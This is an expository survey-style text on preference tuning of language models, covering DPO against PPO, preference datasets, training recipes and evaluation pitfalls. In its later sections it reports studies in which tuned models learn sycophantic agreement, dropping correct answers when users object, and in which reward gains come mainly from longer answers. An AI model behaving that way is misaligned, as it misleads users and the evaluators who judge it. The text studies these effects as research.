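- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops the reference model and adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, which merges the two stages into one.
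- SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model, and uses an answer's average log-probability per token as its reward.

IPO's target gap is 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. The gap in the worked example is also 5, so IPO would stop there, while DPO would keep widening it. But IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap, so it is the same for the last two rows of the table, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too.

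None of these variants had clearly beaten the original by mid-2024. Ivison and colleagues wrote that earlier comparisons had found little difference in performance among them, so they used plain DPO in their comparison with PPO.

### DPO against PPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported the first comparison between DPO and PPO, using models with up to 6 billion parameters, and the results favoured DPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither model had seen in preference tuning, although both did worse than the human-written summaries.

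PPO may not have been at its best in these tests. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't find settings that made a publicly available PPO model better than the untuned base model, so they used a different method as a stand-in for PPO. Their results are good evidence that DPO could match PPO as most teams were able to run it in 2023, but weaker evidence of what PPO can do after careful tuning.

Ivison and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They started from the supervised version of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and trained it on each of five public preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Both methods used the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 per dataset, and PPO used them to train its reward model. They tested every model on 11 benchmarks. Before preference tuning, the model averaged 56.8 overall, 45.1 on coding and 91.8 on safety.

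| Preference data | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

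PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its clearest advantage was in coding, at 2.9 points, and it was 1.3 points better at reasoning. DPO was 2.5 points better at truthfulness.

The researchers also credit PPO with a 2.3-point gain in safety, but almost all of it comes from one dataset, the Chatbot Arena pairs. These pairs record the choices of volunteers, who seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Both methods made the model less safe when trained on this data, DPO more so than PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods differ by less than a point, and DPO is slightly ahead on three. These results therefore provide little evidence that PPO makes models safer when the data is reasonable.

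The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, a spread about nine times PPO's average advantage over DPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on UltraFeedback slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results in mathematics.

Xu and colleagues found larger differences. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, and used GPT-4 to compare the results. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. On SafeRLHF, the filtered version of DPO gave safe answers 95.8% of the time and PPO 99.5%, and PPO's answers were also considerably more helpful.

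The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in programming. On the hardest APPS problems, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 3.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 9.1% after PPO, and 3.7% after an iterative form of DPO that trains on pairs made from the model's own new attempts. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the score was 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO, but zero after ordinary DPO, because the model began writing meaningless fragments of code.

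A score of zero suggests that training broke down, so it is a poor guide to how DPO usually performs. In the programming tests, PPO's reward came from running each program against test cases, without a learned reward model, so the tests didn't compare two ways of learning from human preferences. PPO's setup was closer to what developers now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Still, iterative DPO used the same test cases to label its pairs and didn't improve on supervised fine-tuning, so PPO's advantage can't come only from a more accurate signal.

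Both teams tuned PPO carefully, which probably explains much of their disagreement with the original DPO paper. Their results are fairly consistent with each other. Well-tuned PPO is a little better than DPO for general chat and can be a lot better for tasks such as programming, where answers are right or wrong. Both studies date from 2024 and mostly used models built on Llama 2, so the exact margins may not hold for current models.

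For a small team in 2023 or 2024, an extra 0.7 points was a weak reason to choose PPO, which ran four models instead of DPO's two, especially when a bad setting could leave the model worse than before. A large developer could spread the cost of a good PPO set-up over many models, and its gains were largest in the skills customers were starting to pay for.

### What DPO gives up by training on a fixed dataset

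PPO applies the penalty for drift to answers the model generates during training. DPO applies it only to the two answers in each stored pair, so its loss doesn't directly limit drift on answers that aren't in the data.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has only three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The data consists of one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer's probability is zero, regardless of the probabilities of the other two. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty for giving an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

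Real models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so this is an extreme case. But the researchers saw a milder version in a very small network with eight possible prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though the data didn't cover it. The researchers also prove that any policy PPO can reach by exploiting errors in its reward model minimizes DPO's loss too, so DPO can over-optimize even without a reward model.

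DPO's results also depend on how closely the stored answers match what the model would write. "Direct Preference Optimization" recommends starting from the model that wrote the answers, or first fine-tuning on the preferred ones. When Xu and colleagues skipped this step on SafeRLHF, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers, the rate rose to 71.8%, before they filtered any pairs. PPO reached 99.5% without that fine-tuning, since it trained on answers the model had just written.

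A developer who uses PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers, because the reward model can score new answers. When Ivison and colleagues did this with prompts from the training set of a grade-school mathematics benchmark, using the large reward model, accuracy on the benchmark's test problems rose from 46% to 62%. This seems to help mainly when a developer wants to improve a particular skill. When Ivison and colleagues mixed mathematics and coding prompts into the general set, the overall average fell slightly, from 62.8 to 62.4.

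DPO and reinforcement learning also differ in how the developer controls drift from the reference model. In DPO, β and the dataset together determine the target of training, and Lambert describes the resulting distance as static. With reinforcement learning, a developer can raise or lower the penalty during the run if the model is drifting too fast or too slowly.

Iterative DPO recovers some of the quality lost by training on a fixed dataset, since each round uses new answers from the model, labelled by a reward model or other judge. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues measured quality with a reward model not used in training. Ordinary DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. On SafeRLHF, four rounds of iterative DPO brought the share of safe answers to 99.9%, but the model was still much less helpful than the one trained with PPO. Like Apertus's online DPO, iterative DPO needs extra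 sampling and a judge, but no critic.

GRPO is still reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need a critic either, because it uses the average reward of a group of answers instead. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* estimates that GRPO needs about 140 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, the same as DPO, if the rewards don't come from another large model. GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling, because it has to generate several answers per prompt.

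## Preference data, shared code and copied recipes

A team that has settled on DPO or PPO still needs preference pairs, working code and good training settings. In early 2023 small teams had trouble getting these because public preference data was scarce and the companies that knew how to run RLHF generally didn't share what they had learned, as Lambert complained in Interconnects. By the end of the year, anyone could download a large set of pairs, a library for training on them and a list of settings that worked.

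### Paying people to compare answers

Meta paid for more than a million human judgements to make Llama 2-Chat. It first bought example answers for supervised fine-tuning, stopping at 27,540. Its researchers checked 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they put more of their annotation effort into having people compare answers.

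The annotators went on to make 1,418,091 comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and picked one, following separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The annotator also rated the difference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used this rating in the loss for its reward models, where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers:

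loss = −log σ( r_c − r_r − m )

The margin m is larger when the annotator thought one answer was much better, so the reward model has to score the two answers further apart. The two moon-landing answers have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.31 without a margin. If the annotator thought the rocket answer was much better and m is 1, the loss rises to 0.69.

Many of the annotators' choices could be predicted only slightly better than chance. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 81% of the time when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw hardly any difference.

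Meta also had to keep buying preference data, because a reward model loses accuracy when the language model starts writing answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from. The annotators therefore worked in weekly batches on answers from the latest version of the language model. Lambert estimated that a preference dataset broad enough for general use costs millions of dollars, which almost no one except large companies can afford.

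Small teams could turn to free human data instead. Even Meta used about 1.5 million public comparisons to help start its reward models, but more than two-thirds of these came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset was closer to what a chat model needs, with 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness by Meta's count. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explains that Anthropic collected the two parts separately, and that crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers for the harmlessness part. The volunteer project OpenAssistant also published conversations with human ratings, but *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports only 17,966 pairs in that dataset.

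Cui and colleagues considered data the main obstacle to preference tuning in open models. They found existing datasets too small, too narrow (some covered only summarization), or too crude, recording only community votes. HH-RLHF was fairly large, but its answers averaged only 95 tokens, compared with 305 in UltraFeedback. It was also less useful than UltraFeedback for DPO in the 2024 comparison described in the previous section.

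### Asking a language model instead

Meta's tests suggested that a language model could do some of the judging. GPT-4 wasn't trained on Meta's comparisons, but it matched the annotators' choices on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 53.8% for OpenAssistant's public reward model and 63.2% for Meta's own.

Anthropic had already used AI feedback in training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wanted to make an assistant harmless without having people label harmful answers, so they wrote about ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, the model answered provocative prompts, criticized each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

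In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI judgements and human judgements of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

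This saved labor and made the aims of training easier to inspect, because people can read ten principles but can't summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. But the researchers warned that having AI do more of the supervision could make it harder to see how decisions are made.

### How Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback extended AI feedback to general chat, and Cui and colleagues gave the result away. They and the developers who used their data proceeded as follows:

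1. **Collecting prompts.** Cui and colleagues drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two collections that language models had written. The rest covered standard language tasks and questions that tempt a model to repeat falsehoods.
2. **Generating answers.** For each prompt they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. The pool contained models of different sizes from the same family, so that a family's writing style wouldn't reliably signal good or bad answers.
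3. **Scoring.** GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had written criteria for every score and had to give its reasons.
4. **Making pairs.** For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues averaged the four scores, took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three.

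Suppose the four answers about the moon landing average 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. The first becomes the chosen answer, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being rejected. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected answer at random, instead of always using the worst one, because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task.

Anthropic had used AI judgements for harmlessness and kept people for helpfulness. UltraFeedback has AI scores for helpfulness and none for harmlessness.

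GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time.

The researchers also trained reward models on the data and tested them on human choices. Adding three public human datasets to UltraFeedback raised average accuracy on four tests from 66.8% to 71.0%, but three of the tests came from those same datasets. On the fourth, which neither reward model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The extra human data therefore seems to have added little beyond GPT-4's scores when the reward models faced new kinds of questions.

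### The Zephyr recipe

UltraFeedback came out in the same month as Zephyr, so a lack of suitable data was part of the reason a successful DPO model took time to appear. Tunstall and colleagues used the new preference pairs to fine-tune Mistral 7B, then the strongest base model of its size, and published every step.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first model, trained on the whole set, made capitalization mistakes and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The researchers then corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues. They trained on these once, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 512 examples per batch.

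They then ran DPO for three passes through the UltraFeedback pairs, or about 6,000 updates, with β = 0.1, 32 pairs per batch and a much lower learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. A base model that skipped the supervised stage learned nothing useful from the pairs.

The code came from TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training. TRL offered both PPO and DPO, but according to Interconnects, its PPO differed from common industry practice because its critic was a small extra layer on the model being trained, while many successful company recipes used a separate model. A newcomer who downloaded TRL's PPO therefore needed to do more work to reproduce those recipes.

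Hugging Face also published the *alignment handbook*, a code repository with all the settings and instructions for training the models, and released the cleaned datasets. Other teams could then repeat the work without having to find the learning rate or write filters themselves.

### Reusing the settings at 70 billion parameters

For Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues reused Zephyr's preference pairs and DPO settings to train models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Lambert wrote that the first 70-billion-parameter run worked, and that no first run had succeeded before in his machine-learning career.

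Tülu 2 started from Llama 2 instead of Mistral, and its supervised data contained 326,154 examples from people and language models. The team used its own DPO code, written for Google's processors, in place of TRL. But the two projects shared the preference data and the settings, so these probably account for much of the success. Lambert credited the low learning rate, but also suspected that something about UltraFeedback suited DPO.

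Large models were still expensive to train, even with a free recipe. The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI processors, and Lambert thanked Google for providing hardware for free. Smaller models, though, had come to require mainly a few processor-days and the time of someone who could follow instructions.

### Making pairs without a strong judge

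Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute released in 2024, used the same approach on a larger scale. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tülu 3's makers started with 271,000 prompts, collected answers from strong models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and had GPT-4o score them. The scoring cost about $10,000, or less than 4 cents per prompt.

Geng and colleagues then showed that most of this expense was unnecessary. They hypothesized that preference tuning can improve a model even when the chosen answer in each pair is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one. They called the difference in quality between the two answers the *delta*.

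In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings taught it to imitate them, and the average fell to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised the average to 81. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so the model learned to add headings and used far more than either answer contained. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1.

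They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. The correct rule can be represented as an arrow, and each of two teachers as an arrow of the same length that points somewhat in the wrong direction. If the cosine of the angle between a teacher's arrow and the correct one is 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse, they classify only about 60% and 53% of points correctly. Subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better one's gives an arrow that still points partly towards the correct rule, by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and training pushes the student in this direction. The teachers' mistakes also push the student sideways, but with many dimensions these pushes are mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes, so the student usually improves if training doesn't go on too long.

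To test the idea at full scale, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and replaced its answers. A small model wrote all the chosen answers and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge. They used these pairs to train the supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
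|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data: best of several strong models, as scored by GPT-4o | A lower-scoring answer | Various | 63.0 |

The best of the lower-compute datasets matched the original, and generating its answers took about 6% as much compute. Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices didn't improve the average.

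Preference training can make the student worse even when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. This happened to Tülu 3 when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones. Both answers became less likely, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

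The Allen Institute adopted the method for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the reasoning version of the model worse. The same texts helped somewhat when the team paired them with poorer ones and ran DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version, the team used the method alongside a strong judge. The data included 125,000 pairs with Qwen3 32B's response as the preferred one and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one, another 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

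Newer results suggest that this was wise, at least for small models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference datasets on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The model's average on seven benchmarks rose by 3.2 percentage points with a mixed dataset that the Allen Institute had made for a small Olmo 2 model, by 1.3 points with pairs from two Olmo 2 models, and by only 0.2 points with pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

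### How much the data contributes

The choice of dataset can decide whether DPO helps. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight models on five open datasets with the same settings. One of the models, a supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks before DPO. Tülu 3's pairs raised this to 54.0 and UltraFeedback to 51.4, while a dataset of only programming pairs left it at 50.2. Tülu 3's pairs gave the highest average of the five datasets on all eight models.

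Even the good datasets contain many doubtful pairs. The researchers scored every answer with a separate reward model, and in four of the five datasets it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of cases. Some of this disagreement must come from the reward model's own errors. But selecting pairs by these scores, prompt quality and task type produced a dataset 30% smaller than Tülu 3's that raised the Llama model's average to 56.0. Careful selection also helped one stage earlier, with supervised data. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) picked examples from Tülu 3's supervised data and another open collection, SmolTalk. The resulting mixture was 14% smaller than Tülu 3's and matched or outperformed both sources on key benchmarks.

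These studies varied the data but not the algorithm, so they can't show how much the algorithm contributes. The 2024 comparison in the previous section varied both, and the data mattered much more than the algorithm.

Geng and colleagues also found that moving from imitation to preference tuning matters a great deal. They filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. DPO on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers cut it to 56.1. Their pairs from weaker models also worked with SimPO. For general chat, then, a small team gained much more from using a preference loss with good pairs than from picking the best loss. Programming may be an exception, because PPO far outperformed DPO in Xu and colleagues' tests.

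### What a developer takes over from other models

Zephyr's developers hired no annotators and relied on OpenAI's models instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the dialogues, and GPT-4 scored the answers and judged the two main chat tests. A model that has learned GPT-4's preferences has an advantage when GPT-4 is the judge, which Lambert called a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

Because many teams used the same data, its mistakes affected many models. UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so Zephyr and Tülu 2 were both trained on questions from the test. Ivison and colleagues noticed this and left TruthfulQA out when they compared models trained on UltraFeedback with others.

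OpenAI's terms of use also create a legal difficulty, because they forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Someone who downloads a dataset that others made with GPT-4 may never have accepted those terms, so it is unclear how far the terms apply to them. A company that sells a chat model has more reason to worry about this than a university group.

Delta Learning avoids the closed judge, but it still depends on models that another company has already tuned, which for Olmo 3 were Alibaba's Qwen models. A model trained on their outputs can pick up behaviors that nobody intended to train into it.

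Cui and colleagues had warned that AI judges favor certain styles, longer answers and answers in certain positions. Blank and colleagues found a less visible problem, which they call *sycophantic agreement*, where a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then pushed back in 11 ways (such as "That's wrong!"). Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

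Most of the increase came from the 125,000 pairs that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote. Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO trains the student toward whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. When the researchers trained only on pairs from these two models, the student gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, produced rates at least as high as DPO's.

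A developer couldn't have found this by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. None of those 11 showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Mixing teachers seems to help. The part of Olmo 3's data in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, which also used a judge and many models, slightly reduced sycophantic agreement. When Blank and colleagues replaced its answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to more than twice its level after supervised fine-tuning.

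## What preference tuning gained in tests and in products

By the end of 2023 small teams could run DPO cheaply, but it was only worth using if it improved the model. Developers can test this by asking people or another language model which of two answers is better, by giving the model problems with known solutions, or by giving two versions to different groups of customers and comparing how much each group uses the product. Preference tuning brought large gains in comparisons of answers, but changed scores on problems with known solutions much less. Published experiments on customers are rarer, and most come from chatbots built for companionship and entertainment.

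### InstructGPT and its judges

Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and so costs far more to run. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time.

GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had no post-training. To make the comparison fairer, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions when placed before every request. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time over GPT-3 with the best text they found.

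InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT alone 73% of the time, which is the most useful comparison for judging preference tuning. Even this figure includes some benefit from extra human work, since InstructGPT learned from the labelers' rankings as well as their example answers. The paper doesn't test whether writing more example answers would have helped as much.

The labelers who judged the models had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. InstructGPT may also have had an advantage, because the same labelers had produced the training data and most of the prompts came from customers trying out its earlier versions. But a separate group of labelers, who had contributed nothing to the training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

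Labelers also found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text. InstructGPT was also better at following explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs, and customers would notice improvements like these.

Academic tests would have missed much of the gain. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

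### Zephyr with and without DPO

GPT-4 judged both of Zephyr's main chat tests. In MT-Bench, it scores answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, it compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is how often the tested model wins. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in several ways to see what each stage contributed.

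| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone, one pass | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT alone | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (the released Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.60 |

Without SFT, the model had trouble with the conversation format. It would answer a question and then keep printing the markers that separate turns.

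The paper describes the gain from adding DPO to SFT as large on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But after one pass of DPO, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.4 points, and the scores before and after each have a margin of error of about 1.2. The released model, trained for three passes, gained about five points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on MT-Bench, which is better evidence that DPO helped.

The third row of the table shows that good data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered its scores, while training it to prefer those answers to worse ones raised them. Geng and colleagues later found the same pattern with a Llama model (see the previous section).

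Zephyr attracted attention because it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2-Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was tuned using more than a million human judgements, scored 6.86. DPO accounts for only part of Zephyr's score, because Mistral 7B was a very strong base model for its size and SFT alone had already brought it to 6.64. Mistral's own Instruct model scored 6.84.

Llama 2-Chat also stayed ahead of Zephyr on other benchmarks. It won 92.66% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while Zephyr won 90.60%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 2-Chat scored 69.8 and Zephyr 61.4. DPO had made a small model pleasant to talk to but had not given it a large model's knowledge. Tunstall and colleagues reported that Zephyr matched some proprietary models in several MT-Bench categories but was much worse at mathematics and coding.

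### Tülu 2 with and without DPO

Tülu 2 allows a broader comparison because Ivison and colleagues tested it at three sizes and on more kinds of tasks. Each cell in the table gives the score after SFT, then the score after DPO.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4's choices) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (GPT-4's scores) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
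| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Big Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval scores rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points. The smallest gain was at 70 billion parameters, where the model had less room to improve. It lost 13.4% of its comparisons before preference tuning and 4.9% after.

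Some scores for knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming rose and others fell, but the average change across the four tests was less than a point at every model size. This fits with the low learning rate, which lets DPO change how the model answers with little effect on its knowledge.

The two chat tests gave conflicting results for the smallest model. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by 11.2 points but slightly lowered its MT-Bench score, even though GPT-4 judged both. A developer who ran only one test could have concluded that DPO was a great success or that it did nothing for a model of this size, depending on the test.

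The clearest loss was in other languages. Scores on TydiQA fell by 13.5 points at 13 billion parameters and by 17.8 at 70 billion. Ivison and colleagues point out that their training data was mostly English, and suggest adding other languages at both stages. The scoring may also have contributed, because it measures how closely the words of an answer overlap with a reference. A longer answer can lose points even if it is correct, and DPO lengthened the answers of the two larger models most. Whatever the cause, a company with customers outside the English-speaking world would need to look into a drop this large, which neither chat test showed.

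### Why long answers do well

DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers to the AlpacaEval questions by 15% at 7 billion parameters, 37% at 13 billion and 40% at 70 billion. This matters because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, a bias that Tunstall and colleagues named as a limitation of their own results.

Some AlpacaEval results are hard to believe as measures of general quality. The largest Tülu 2 model with DPO won 95.1% of its comparisons, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 91.2%. Yet GPT-4 was far ahead on MT-Bench (9.18 to 7.89) and on school mathematics (95% to 71.5%). The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat also scored higher on AlpacaEval than the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (87.3% to 83.6%), although it solved only 12% of the mathematics problems and GPT-3.5 solved 76%.

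The scores also depend on who runs the test. Zephyr won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons in the Zephyr paper and 86.3% in the Tülu 2 paper, where Ivison and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge because AlpacaEval did not specify one. That choice may explain the gap of about four points, which is about half of what DPO added to the largest Tülu 2 model.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. But length does not explain everything. Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO, yet it scored only about a point higher.

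*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction for answer length. It fits a formula that predicts GPT-4's choice from the identity of the model being tested, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the question, then calculates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal.

The correction uses the same function σ as the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a model's total advantage over its opponent is 1.5, which gives it a win rate of σ(1.5), or 82%. If 0.8 of that advantage comes from writing longer answers, the corrected win rate is σ(0.7), or 67%. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

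Correcting for length can go too far, because answers are sometimes longer for a good reason. Someone who asks how to clean a car may want all the steps. The correction changes how much of the preference for longer answers counts as a sign of quality, from all of it to none. Developers have to ask users to find out whether the corrected or uncorrected score is closer to the truth.

### Leaderboards based on votes

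Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of its visitors, who type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Using human votes avoids GPT-4's bias towards its own style, but length, formatting and flattery can also sway people.

Companies can also influence the ranking through the models they choose to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. It said Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed some of the paper's findings.

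Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because every score contains some random error and the top score is likely to have a large positive one. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Versions do differ in quality, so part of the gain from testing many is real, but the published score doesn't show how much.

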